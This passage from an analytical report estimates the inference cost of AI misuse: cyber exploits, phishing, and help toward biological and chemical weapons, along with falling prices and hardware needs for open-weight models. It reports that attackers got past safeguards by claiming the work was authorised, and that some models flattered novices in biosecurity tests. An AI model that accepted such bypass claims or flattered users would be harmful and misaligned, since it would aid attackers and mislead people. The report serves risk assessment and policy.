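All of these experiments were run by capable researchers who wanted the model to succeed. Evidence from real attackers gives a more mixed picture. Talos, the security research group of the technology company Cisco, collected prompt logs from attackers' computers, where AI coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex keep a record of what the user asked. Biasini (2026) presents the findings in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*

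The attackers used models to write malicious software, expand criminal operations and look for vulnerabilities. Their results depended largely on the skill they already had. Novices wrote malicious programs that technically worked, but they could do little to improve or update them. Experts pushed the models much further and got sophisticated results. Safeguards made little difference to either group. Attackers usually just told the model that the work was authorised, and those who were refused switched to an uncensored model.

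This seems to conflict with Epoch's finding that a model can do the whole job after one instruction. Part of the explanation may be that Epoch's researchers used their own skill to build the set-up, even though they then gave the model little help. A novice would need some of the same skill to build that set-up, but not to download it.

Talos published in early August 2026, before GLM-5.3's weights were available, so its logs come from attackers using older models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, put leading open-weight models only four to seven months behind closed ones, so evidence about what novices can do goes out of date quickly.

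The logs are not a representative sample either. They come from people careless enough to leave them where Talos could find them, and Talos concentrated on cloud-based models, so the most careful attackers and those who run a model on their own machines are probably under-represented. The finding about skill is still useful because it comes from comparing attackers who had similar tools. It suggests that inference was not what limited most of them in mid-2026.

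### Counting vulnerabilities in October 2026

Browser developers published many fixes that month. Firefox 158 fixed 77 flaws, some of which could have let an attacker escape the sandbox (eSecurity Planet, *Firefox 158 Patches 77 Flaws, Including Sandbox Escapes*, 2026). Less than two weeks later, Firefox 159 added 167 more security patches, and a Chrome update fixed 52 flaws, four of them critical (Arghire, *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

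Mozilla has used models from Anthropic and OpenAI to search its own code since February 2026. Antipov reports that Mozilla has since released more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same period of 2025. A rise in fixes can mean that defenders are looking harder, so these numbers do not measure attacks.

Part of the rise also comes from a change in counting. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla used to group memory flaws it found internally under one entry and now publishes a separate notice for each. They add that companies do not have to register flaws they find themselves, so a comparison between two browsers can reflect different reporting habits.

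Even so, the number of fixes matters for the patch gap, because each one is a hint to attackers. If an attacker had a 1% chance of turning any given fix into an exploit, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of at least one success would be 54% with 77 fixes and 81% with 167. Mozilla's search may eventually leave Firefox with fewer flaws, but in the meantime it may give attackers more fixes to study.

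Mozilla has responded by moving to weekly updates. It has also gone back to withholding tests until release if they could reveal how a flaw works. It plans to publish fixes for different layers of protection at different times, so that a patch would help an attacker with only one part of the chain and the attacker would have to find the rest without a patch to work from.

### From a working exploit to a profit

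Xiao, Abbott and colleagues write that the binding constraint on N-day attacks is now "just a few thousand dollars and API access". Their results support this only for writing the exploit. As they point out, an attacker still has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Their Windows exploits, for instance, work only for someone who already has limited access to the machine.

The longer an attacker takes to write a Firefox exploit, the less time they have to use it. The six versions that Epoch tested were current for an average of less than a week each. An attacker who spent 48 hours on an exploit would have had about five days before the next release, and after that could reach only people who had not updated. Microsoft's automatic service takes about a week to update 90% of the Windows machines that companies manage with it. Medical devices and industrial equipment can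 go unpatched for much longer, so an exploit for one of them stays useful for longer and the attacker has less need to hurry.

Getting people to visit the page may cost more than building it. In the university phishing experiment, an automated email cost about three cents and one recipient in ten clicked, so each click cost about 30 cents. If 3% of those who click use a vulnerable version of Firefox, each victim costs $10 to reach. An attacker who wants 1,000 victims has to send about 333,000 emails for $10,000, ten times the price of one more exploit. At that volume, spam filters would probably start blocking the emails before they were all sent.

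The attacker then has to turn stolen passwords and cookies into money, and faces the same obstacles as any other fraudster, such as banks that ask for a second confirmation. Smart contracts are unusual because the exploit itself moves the money, but harm still depends more on the target than on the number of exploits. In one part of the smart-contract study, models exploited 19 flaws, and two of them accounted for 92% of the simulated takings.

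An attacker who targets one person avoids most of the cost of delivery. A spy agency that wants an official's files needs that official to open the page only once, and it might be willing to pay $95,000 for an exploit it uses a single time.

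## Estimating the inference in help with biological and chemical weapons

Biological and chemical weapons are the standard example of harm from a few answers by a capable model. According to the usual argument, some people want to kill on a large scale but lack the expertise, a model could supply it over a series of conversations, and a single success would be a catastrophe. If that is right, the price of inference would not prevent the harm.

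An assessor can check the price of the inference with a short calculation. It is much harder to find out whether a lack of expertise stops would-be attackers, because so few people have tried. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Steph Batalis of Georgetown University counts fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history.

### What limits each stage

An attacker has to plan the attack, acquire materials, do the laboratory work and release the product. Planning depends almost entirely on information, so a model should help most there. However, Longterm Wiki's *Is EA Biosecurity Work Limited to Restricting LLM Biological Use?* reports that a 2024 RAND study found no statistically significant difference in viability between biological attack plans that people wrote with and without a language model. The study used the models of the time and stopped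 at a written plan, so it provides little evidence about later models or later stages of an attack.

At the next stage, the materials are the constraint. An attacker needs money, willing suppliers and somewhere to work, and advice can't replace any of these. Transformer gives the example of scientists who in 2017 used made-to-order DNA, which cost about $100,000, to rebuild a virus that is harmless to humans. A model could still help with the logistics, and not every supplier screens its DNA orders.

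People disagree most about the laboratory work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot study with untrained staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, starts from the view that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio, a pandemic-preparedness nonprofit, argue that this view lumps together very different skills. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks alone, and can learn to run a whole procedure in weeks to months. By their estimate, only the ability to diagnose failures that no manual describes takes years, and they think the simplest route to a weapon does not require it.

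If they are right, a great many people already have the hands-on skill. Jia and colleagues cite an estimate of 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in the US in 2022 alone. With so many trained people and so few attacks, motive must be what trained people most often lack. A model would then increase the danger most by helping people who have the motive but not the training.

Attackers who get through every earlier stage can still fail at release. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made a nerve agent and used it on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and severely injuring 50. Transformer reports that the cult's original plan could have killed hundreds of people, potentially thousands. According to the researcher David Manheim, the cult had not worked out where and how to release its weapon, so the main limit was a lack of information. Most AI tests cover only design and production,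 so release is the least understood stage.

The two kinds of weapon also differ in how harm grows. A chemical doesn't reproduce, so the number of victims depends on how much the attackers make and how widely they spread it. Making more takes materials and equipment, which extra tokens can't replace. A contagious pathogen can spread by itself from one small release.

### The price of a year's advice

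Suppose a person consults a model 2,000 times during a project, and that each question and answer together take 2,000 tokens:

2,000 exchanges × 2,000 tokens = 4 million tokens

At the prices used for the romance scam, $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, this costs between $8 and $32, depending on how much of the text the model writes. If the model rereads 20,000 tokens of earlier discussion before each reply, that adds $80. Using 5,000 tokens of hidden reasoning per reply adds another $80, for a total of at most $192.

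Real use appears to be lower. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recorded how much novices used models during an eight-week laboratory trial. The novices averaged 23 prompts a day, or about 900 over the 39 sessions, which is less than half of the assumed 2,000 and fits Redwood Research's working assumption that an attack might take hundreds of queries. Each novice's total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. Even if the model wrote all of the heaviest user's tokens, they would cost $11, not counting any rereading. The Brexit botnet's posts took more than three times as many tokens.

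The trial covered only part of the pathway, and a real project could last longer. But someone who sent 23 prompts every day for a year would spend about $800, including the cost of rereading and hidden reasoning. That is less than 1% of what the scientists paid for DNA in 2017. A token limit tight enough to interfere with such a project would also stop an ordinary student who uses a model every day.

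The trial also provides a rough test of whether people who use more inference succeed more often. On the one task that enough people completed for a comparison, Hong and colleagues found no clear link between how many tokens participants used and whether they succeeded. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fairly strong link, but it does not support the idea that harm would rise in proportion to output.

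### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI's effect on biology, ran this trial in the summer of 2025. It recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other could use only the internet. The participants worked without guidance and used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

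Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled all the results and estimated that a model made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that this gives "some confidence there was not a large effect".

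The trial supports only modest confidence because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without a model and 40% with one. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of finishing. Partial progress gives a little more information. The researchers tracked 22 steps within the tasks, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

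The trial also made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and participants did not have to join the separate tasks into one project or hide what they were doing. The results therefore apply only to the laboratory stage.

### How much of the failure was bad advice

Many people took the result as proof that hands-on skill was the barrier. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, tested this explanation by using chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to reconstruct what went wrong in one of the core tasks. Before the hands-on work, participants had to pick the right materials from a list and choose a suitable method, both of which they could do entirely on a computer.

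The original analysis counted 56 people in the group with models as having chosen correctly, because their orders included the correct materials. But many had also ordered other materials and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

Of the 60 people who had ordered materials, 12 succeeded and 48 failed. Among those who failed, 31 had an unworkable plan and 17 had a workable one. Bad information was therefore involved in about two-thirds of the failures, and it often came from the models. The group without models did slightly better on this task, with 14 successes.

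If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate as the 29, about 25 would have completed the task, roughly twice the actual number. This is probably an upper limit, because people who picked the right materials may also have been better at the practical work. Hands-on skill still mattered, since more than half of those with a workable plan failed.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. This is evidence that the advice has improved, but novices might still fail to carry it out. It also shows why the number of answers is a poor measure of danger, since a novice given a confident wrong answer may lose weeks before discovering the error.

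### Tests that stay on a computer

Models helped much more when the work did not involve a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biological weapons, allowing up to 13 hours for some. Access to 2025 models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, an increase of about three and a half times. The paper's figure of 4.16 times more accurate is a ratio of odds, not of accuracy.

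Novices with models outperformed experts without them on three of the four problem sets with expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices were probably overriding or misusing good answers. About 90% of the novices with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards.

On one long task, participants with access to the models scored about the same as those without. Everyone had received the key scientific paper at the start, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this turned a search for information into a reading exercise. If so, an attacker who already has the right documents would gain less from a model. The evidence is weak, however, because some models refused to answer and the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions.

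Developers have run their own trials. Anthropic tested whether Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 helped novices with acquiring a biological weapon and found notable uplift, which was part of why it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants, too few to measure an effect precisely.

For later models, Anthropic and Google asked experts to try to get help with designing, producing and releasing a biological threat. According to Transformer's summary of the tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, models generally sped up experts' research but confused novices, because they flattered the user, left out detail and showed poor strategic judgement. In December 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. These results are already dated, because Anthropic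 alone has since built several models stronger than Opus 4.6, including Claude Mythos Preview.

### What trials can show about a determined attacker

The strongest reason for reassurance is that most novices failed even though they had a well-stocked laboratory and nothing to hide. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that they needed to see techniques that text describes poorly. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong track records. The median forecast was that 27% of the group with models would finish, five times the actual share. After seeing the result, respondents lowered their forecasts to 7% if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% if it did so in 2030. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* reported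 in September 2026 that quite a few scientists consider existing measures sufficient.

However, trials go out of date quickly. METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation that worked on the trial, notes that developers launched four leading models while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, but even then each result would apply to models that developers had already replaced. The forecasts for 2026 and 2030 also predate the finding that so many failures came from bad advice, so they may be too low.

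Trials this small also cannot detect rare successes. If a model enabled one in 1,000 novices to succeed where they would otherwise have failed, a group of 77 would include no such person about 93% of the time. Participants worked four hours a day for eight weeks, and the rules barred them from studying the tasks at home. Someone determined to carry out an attack could work for a year or recruit a trained helper.

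Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about sophisticated attackers than about novices. A disgruntled virologist already has the hands-on skill, so beginners' failures are no reassurance about such a person. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases of scientists using Claude for biological research that it considered concerning, and said it had blocked them, according to Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*. These cases do not show that the scientists meant harm or that they got anything from Claude that they lacked.

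To measure that, researchers would need trials with experts. METR expects these to be much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define. The existing trial is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn typical beginners into competent virologists, but weak evidence about what a trained person could do with a 2026 model.

### Setting one disaster against many frauds

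Even a slight chance of success can matter if the damage is large enough. The chance that an attack succeeds is roughly the product of the chances at its four stages, so if a model makes the laboratory stage 1.4 times as likely to succeed and changes nothing else, the whole attack also becomes 1.4 times as likely to succeed.

Suppose that there is one serious attempt a year, and that it has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage without a model. With a model, the chance rises to 0.14%:

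extra expected harm = attempts per year × rise in chance of success × damage

1 × 0.04% × $1 trillion = $400 million a year

The average loss in the FBI's 2025 complaints of cyber-enabled fraud was about $39,000, so this equals the harm from roughly 10,300 frauds. Nearly every year would pass without a disaster, so a count of actual incidents would make the risk look like zero.

The 1.4 is the only measured input, and it comes from a trial that could not rule out zero effect. The other inputs are guesses, and changing them one at a time gives very different answers.

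| Assumption changed | Extra expected harm per year | Equivalent number of average frauds |
|---|---|---|
| None | $400 million | 10,300 |
| The model makes success 2.62 times as likely, the top of the trial's range | $1.6 billion | 41,500 |
| The model makes success 0.74 times as likely, the bottom of the range | $260 million less harm | 6,700 fewer |
| One serious attempt every ten years | $40 million | 1,000 |
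| A successful attack kills 14 people, as in Tokyo | $56,000 | 1 or 2 |

The last row values each death at $10 million, which matches the threshold Parry's group used to define a large outbreak, 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. If most successful attacks would be as limited as past ones, the expected harm falls almost to zero. The argument therefore depends on the chance of an attack far worse than any terrorist has carried out.

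Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters how likely people were to cause such an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median answer was 0.3% before they saw the trial's result, 0.2% afterwards, and 0.7% on the assumption that a repeat of the trial would find a fivefold uplift. Going from 0.3% to 0.7% adds $4 billion in expected harm, as much as about 100,000 average frauds. But some of this increase may come from what forecasters would infer about AI in general from such a result, rather than from novices doing better in the laboratory.

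The forecasters also disagreed widely. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the chance at 0.005% or lower and another quarter at 1% or higher, although their answers later moved closer together. To match the $893 million in AI-related losses reported to the FBI for 2025, a model would have to raise the risk by about 0.09 percentage points. How large an increase that is depends on the starting estimate. It is a 9% increase from 1% and a 30% increase from 0.3%, but from 0.005%, the model would have to make an outbreak about 19 times as likely.

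The trial's range for a model's effect runs from 0.74 to 2.62, a factor of less than four, while the middle half of the forecasts spans a factor of 200. Better trials would narrow the first range but would do little to reduce uncertainty about how many people will seriously attempt an attack, or how many would die if one succeeded.

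## Testing the estimate against falling prices

The price of inference is falling, so an attacker who cannot afford a task this year may be able to afford it next year. An estimate of the inference cost of a misuse pathway is therefore soon out of date. To correct for this, an assessor needs to know how fast the price is falling and whether a lower price would change what the attacker can do.

### Two costs that move in opposite directions

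The price of a fixed level of capability is falling fast. In March 2023 GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, at $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024 Microsoft's small model Phi 4 scored 53% at $0.12 per million, according to price data from Epoch AI. Matching GPT-4 on this test became about 300 times cheaper in 21 months.

The cost of the best available performance, however, has risen. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the cost of running the record-holding models through tests of science, mathematics and software engineering rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the newer models were larger or generated more hidden reasoning. If the price of inference falls tenfold but the next improvement takes 100 times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

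Some of the extra spending reflects bigger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a model needs more tokens for a day's work than for an hour's, just as a person needs more time. The cost stays at the same fraction of a human's wage up to a point, after which each further gain takes more and more inference.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord tried to measure this second effect by using a chart from METR to estimate what AI agents cost per hour of human work they replace. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on software tasks that take a person 45 minutes, but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, the same as a human engineer. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at the limit of its ability. Ord warns that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and may be several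 times too high. The chart also shows how much an agent was allowed to spend on each task, which can be far more than a typical success costs.

Falling prices make an attack cheaper if the task stays equally hard. Writing a plausible political post is no harder than it was in 2023, and neither is the chemistry of a nerve agent. Writing exploits can get harder, because defenders use new models to remove the flaws that are easiest to find. Someone attacking well-maintained software may therefore have to keep paying for something close to the best model, while someone attacking an unpatched medical device does not.

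### How fast the price is falling

Published rates of price decline range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year, mostly because the studies measure different things. The highest come from Epoch AI's 2025 study, which tracked the price per token of matching an earlier model's score. That price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, and by a factor of 40 a year for GPT-4's score on the science questions. The data run from April 2023 to March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, and the fastest declines came in the last year of that period.

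A price per token can mislead when models use very different numbers of tokens. Gundlach and colleagues therefore multiplied the tokens each model used on a whole test by the lowest price on offer at the time. They then fitted this equation to data from April 2024 to November 2025:

log(cost of the test) = a + b × score + c × time in years

The score here is on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. For a given score, the cost falls by a factor of e^(−c) a year. Among models that offered the best value when they appeared, the cost fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on the science test and 11.7 on competition mathematics. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software bugs, the factor was 4.7, but the plausible range ran from a 32-fold fall to a rise of almost half. SWE-bench Verified is the closest of the three tests to exploit writing, so its rate is the most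 useful to an assessor, but it is also the least certain.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) has since given a similar rate of decline, very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. In one of its examples, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, but each token was more expensive, so the total cost fell only to a third. A threefold fall in eight months is about fivefold in a year. The newsletter also describes Epoch's 2025 study as less than ideal evidence because the study left out the longer outputs of reasoning models and probably gave too much credit to models trained to do well on tests.

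The rate also depends on how demanding the task is. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores on the science test, but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. They suggest that some methods of making models cheaper, such as distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, do more for highly capable models than for weak ones. An assessor should therefore expect the price of help with a newly possible task to fall much faster than the price of simple text, which was already cheap.

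List prices fall more slowly still, because a company can keep its price and offer a better model. Du (2026) found in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that list prices halve every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that input prices fell about 60-fold between GPT-3 in 2020 and a budget model in 2026, or roughly twofold a year. It also reports that budget models now match the flagship models of one quarter earlier on most tests of professional and agentic work. An attacker who switches to each new budget model gets the faster rate, but the price may not fall at all for one who keeps using the same model.

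For someone running an open-weight model, the best guide is probably Gundlach and colleagues' finding that prices for the best-value open-weight models fell about 4.6-fold a year. Competition between hosting companies keeps these prices close to the cost of the chips. Better hardware explains only a small part of the fall, and the rest, about threefold a year, comes from better models and software. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adopts the same estimate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 6.8. Hardware gains have since sped up a little. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that hardware performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, though in spurts.

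These rates could slow. Epoch AI's newsletter notes that models below some size may be too small for general agentic work however well they are trained, and that heavily distilled models tend to be brittle outside tests. Demand is also pushing prices up. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply capacity. Dwarkesh's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* reports that short-term chip rental prices have risen more than 40% from their low in February 2026.

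### How long an attacker has to wait

If a task costs C today and its price falls by a factor of r each year, it will cost C / r^t after t years. It comes within a budget B when:

waiting time in years = log(C / B) / log(r)

If the price falls tenfold a year, a task that costs $100,000 comes within a $1,000 budget after two years. The time this takes depends heavily on how fast the price falls.

| Fall per year | Where the rate comes from | Wait for $100,000 to become $1,000 |
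|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | List prices of mid-range models (Du) | 10.3 years |
| 1.7-fold | Lowest scores on the science test (Gundlach and colleagues) | 8.7 years |
| 4.6-fold | Best-value open-weight models, same test | 3.0 years |
| 10-fold | Upper end of Epoch AI's 2026 range | 2.0 years |
| 31-fold | Highest scores on the science test (Gundlach and colleagues) | 1.3 years |

A 40% rise in chip prices makes much less difference than the choice of rate. If the price otherwise falls fivefold a year, such a rise adds about two and a half months to the wait.

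The formula applies only once some model can do the task. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, failed every attempt at a full Windows exploit, so an attacker with no better model had no price C to put into the formula. A large initial cost can also disappear suddenly if somebody publishes a working set-up. An attacker with $10,000 who faces the $95,000 cost of a first Firefox exploit would otherwise wait about 18 months at the open-weight rate.

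In a repeated search, an assessor also has to avoid counting the same progress twice. The rates of price decline from tests hold the score constant, so they already include the benefit of better models. An assessor who applies a tenfold fall in price and then doubles the chance of success per try will probably underestimate the wait.

### How much a campaign can save

The opposite limit applies to someone who can already afford the campaign. If inference makes up a share s of the total cost and its price falls by a factor of f, then:

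new total cost = old total cost × (1 − s + s / f)

Even if inference becomes free, the total cost falls by no more than inference's share of it, s. Suppose a campaign costs $1 million and inference accounts for 5% of that. A tenfold fall in the price of inference saves $45,000, and free inference saves $50,000. If the operator spends the $50,000 on expanding every part of the campaign by the same proportion, the campaign grows by about 5%.

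If inference makes up a third of a campaign's cost, as it would for the Brexit botnet with discarded drafts and purchased accounts, free inference would allow a campaign 50% larger on the same budget. If it makes up 90%, the campaign could be ten times as large. An assessor can therefore use inference's share of the cost to estimate how far a price collapse could increase additive harm, assuming that the operator can find an audience for the extra output.

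Many campaigns fall between these cases, because the attacker can afford some of the costs but not all of them. If everything other than inference costs K, only B − K is left to pay for it, and the wait becomes:

waiting time in years = log(C / (B − K)) / log(r)

For instance, suppose a group has $100,000 and wants to run a campaign that needs $200,000 of inference and $80,000 of other things. The other costs leave $20,000 for inference, so if the price of inference falls tenfold a year, the group must wait a year. An estimate that ignored the other costs would put the wait at about four months, the time it takes the price to halve. If the other costs were $110,000, the group couldn't afford the campaign even if inference were free.

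The effect of falling inference prices differs greatly between the pathways assessed so far. Running 10,000 conversational agents for a year costs about $1.75 million in inference but only about $1,000 in accounts, so a group with $51,000 could afford it after 1.5 to 2.2 years if inference prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year. By contrast, a year of advice on a biological weapon already costs at most about $800. Cheaper advice wouldn't help anyone who can't pay for the laboratory and materials, and would save little for anyone who can.

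The cost-share limit assumes that the attacker keeps working in the same way. In a scam compound where people write nearly all the messages, inference is close to 0% of the cost, but a price collapse could still matter because a model could replace the people. If a trafficked worker costs the group $10 a day and a model that handles the same conversations costs about $19, a fivefold annual fall in price would make the model cheaper in about five months. An assessor should therefore calculate the share twice, once for the current campaign and once for a version in which a model does the work.

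### Ord's two versions of the argument about weights

The analysis so far takes the price of inference as given. In the February 2025 essay published by Forethought, Ord considered what would follow if developers came to rely on inference, so that every user needed far more of it to get the best results. He imagined that training stops at roughly the level of GPT-4 while the inference used for each answer grows 100-fold. Someone who stole the weights would avoid the cost of training but would still have to pay for inference, which is by far the larger cost for anyone using the model at scale. Open-weight models would also lose some of their value to users, and Ord concluded that they would pose less danger of spreading harmful capabilities.

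The argument works well for scale-limited harm, because an operator who needs a million replies must pay for a million replies, even with free weights. For single-query harm, it has a gap that Ord (2025) addressed eight months later in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report published in October. He wrote that heavy inference would only "somewhat" reduce the risks of open weights and the value of securing closed ones. Someone who needs high performance on only a few tasks, such as getting information about chemical or biological weapons, can pay for a great deal of inference on each, which makes more models good enough to be dangerous.

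The February essay already contained most of the argument for this qualification. In a separate passage on regulation, Ord noted that someone could use 100,000 times the normal inference on a few important tasks and match the results of a much larger model. He treated this as a problem for laws that single out models by training compute, but did not apply it to stolen or open weights until the October version.

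A rough rule from Ord's February essay shows how much the qualification matters. He suggests that a tenfold increase in inference is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training. A model trained with a tenth of the compute would then need about 27 times as much inference to catch up, since 10^(1/0.7) ≈ 27. Suppose a question costs ten cents on the stronger model and 27 times as much on the weaker one. A novice with 900 questions, about as many as participants asked in the eight-week laboratory trial, would pay about $2,400 instead of $90. An operator who needs a million answers of the same kind would pay $2.7 million instead of $100,000. The higher price would only inconvenience a determined novice, but it could end the operator's campaign.

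How far money can make up for a weaker model is uncertain. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares models on a test of reasoning over long documents. Models trained with about a tenth of the compute needed about ten times as many tokens to reach the same score, which is cheaper than Ord's rule implies. But MIRI also found that more inference stopped helping beyond a certain point. Ord accepts that such plateaus exist and that getting past them takes substantial research, though he notes that companies keep finding ways to raise them.

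The plateau matters most for few-answers pathways, where a model whose performance levels off below the required quality is useless at any budget. Ord says that extra inference helps most when someone can check the answer objectively, as in mathematics and programming. It should therefore help less with weapons information than with writing exploits.

Falling prices weaken both versions over time. If prices fall fivefold a year, a 27-fold premium disappears in about two years, along with the protection the public got from the high cost of a million answers. Ord similarly told 80,000 Hours that he did not expect such systems to "stay expensive forever" and that how fast prices fell would determine how quickly the systems reached society.

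### Leicht's case for short-term protection

The political analyst Anton Leicht was more hopeful. In *The Politics of Inference Scaling*, written after OpenAI announced o3 but before it released the model, he called the move to heavy inference "pretty good for preventing misuse in the short term". He argued that extortionists and similar attackers would gladly use a cheap tool but would generally not spend heavily on computing. To get the best results, they would have to go through one of the few companies with enough chips, and those companies have good defences against jailbreaks and strong commercial reasons not to help criminals.

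The costs at the time made this plausible. Gundlach and colleagues cite a figure of about $3,000 per task for o3 at its highest setting on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles. Ord told 80,000 Hours that a person would solve one of these puzzles for less than $5. Few criminals would pay $3,000 for that. But puzzles that people find easy are a poor guide to the price of misuse, because an attacker could hire a person for $5 instead of using the model. The relevant comparison is with work that skilled people charge a lot for or refuse to do.

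The argument depends on costs much higher than those measured for that kind of work. Automated spear-phishing emails cost about three cents each, and an eight-week romance scam costs about $36 in inference. Even at Ord's high estimate of $350 an hour, o3 would cost $525 for a task that takes an engineer an hour and a half. The Firefox exploits are the most expensive of these examples, at about $1,000 each once the set-up worked, and an extortion group could pay for one out of a single successful fraud. Cost still excludes some people, including anyone who would have to build the Firefox set-up from nothing, but not the organised criminals in Leicht's argument.

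Leicht's other premise, that attackers would have to go through a few well-defended companies, held up better for a while. It holds only while open-weight models can't do the same work. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model was 6 to 7 months behind closed models in cyber capabilities. During those months, companies can refuse requests and close accounts, which protects the public even when inference is cheap. Leicht's argument combines the two barriers, but the evidence for this one is stronger.

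Leicht did not expect the relief to last. He was certain that costs would fall far enough for people to run such models outside the large companies, and he worried that legislators would exempt open-source models from new laws while misuse looked expensive. The waiting-time formula supports that worry. If the price of a capability that costs $3,000 per task falls 5- to 10-fold a year, someone with $100 can afford it after 1.5 to 2.1 years, and an exemption written in the meantime could easily still be in force.

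## Finding out who can run a capable enough model

As long as only closed models can help with a dangerous task, anyone who wants that help has to get past a provider. Once an open-weight model can help too, they need only a computer that can run it, which might be a laptop or a rack of data-centre chips. An assessor therefore has to find the smallest open-weight model that is good enough for a given pathway and work out who has the hardware to run it.

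Small open-weight models write well enough to produce fake social media posts and phishing emails. The open-weight models that can write difficult exploits are 10 to 25 times larger than anything that counts as small here, although people often speak of "small open models" as if the two properties came together.

### How much memory a model takes

A model runs at a useful speed only if all its parameters fit in fast memory. The minimum is:

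memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers often publish models with 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter. Engineers can compress a model by rounding each parameter to 8 bits (one byte) or 4 bits (half a byte). At 4 bits, a model with 30 billion parameters needs 30 billion × 0.5 bytes, or 15 gigabytes. The sizes of the two GLM models below come from *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

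| Model | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 14 GB | 7 GB | 3.5 GB |
| 30 billion parameters | 60 GB | 30 GB | 15 GB |
| GLM-5.3 Flash (320 billion) | 640 GB | 320 GB | 160 GB |
| GLM-5.3 (753 billion) | 1,506 GB | 753 GB | 377 GB |

The model also needs memory for the text it is processing. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory would struggle to run a 15-gigabyte model, but one with 32 gigabytes would have plenty of room.

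As with the V100s, speed depends on how fast the computer can read the parameters. A laptop that reads 100 gigabytes a second can write six or seven tokens a second with a 15-gigabyte model, so it would need about eight and a half days to write the Brexit botnet's 4.9 million tokens. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it would finish in two days.

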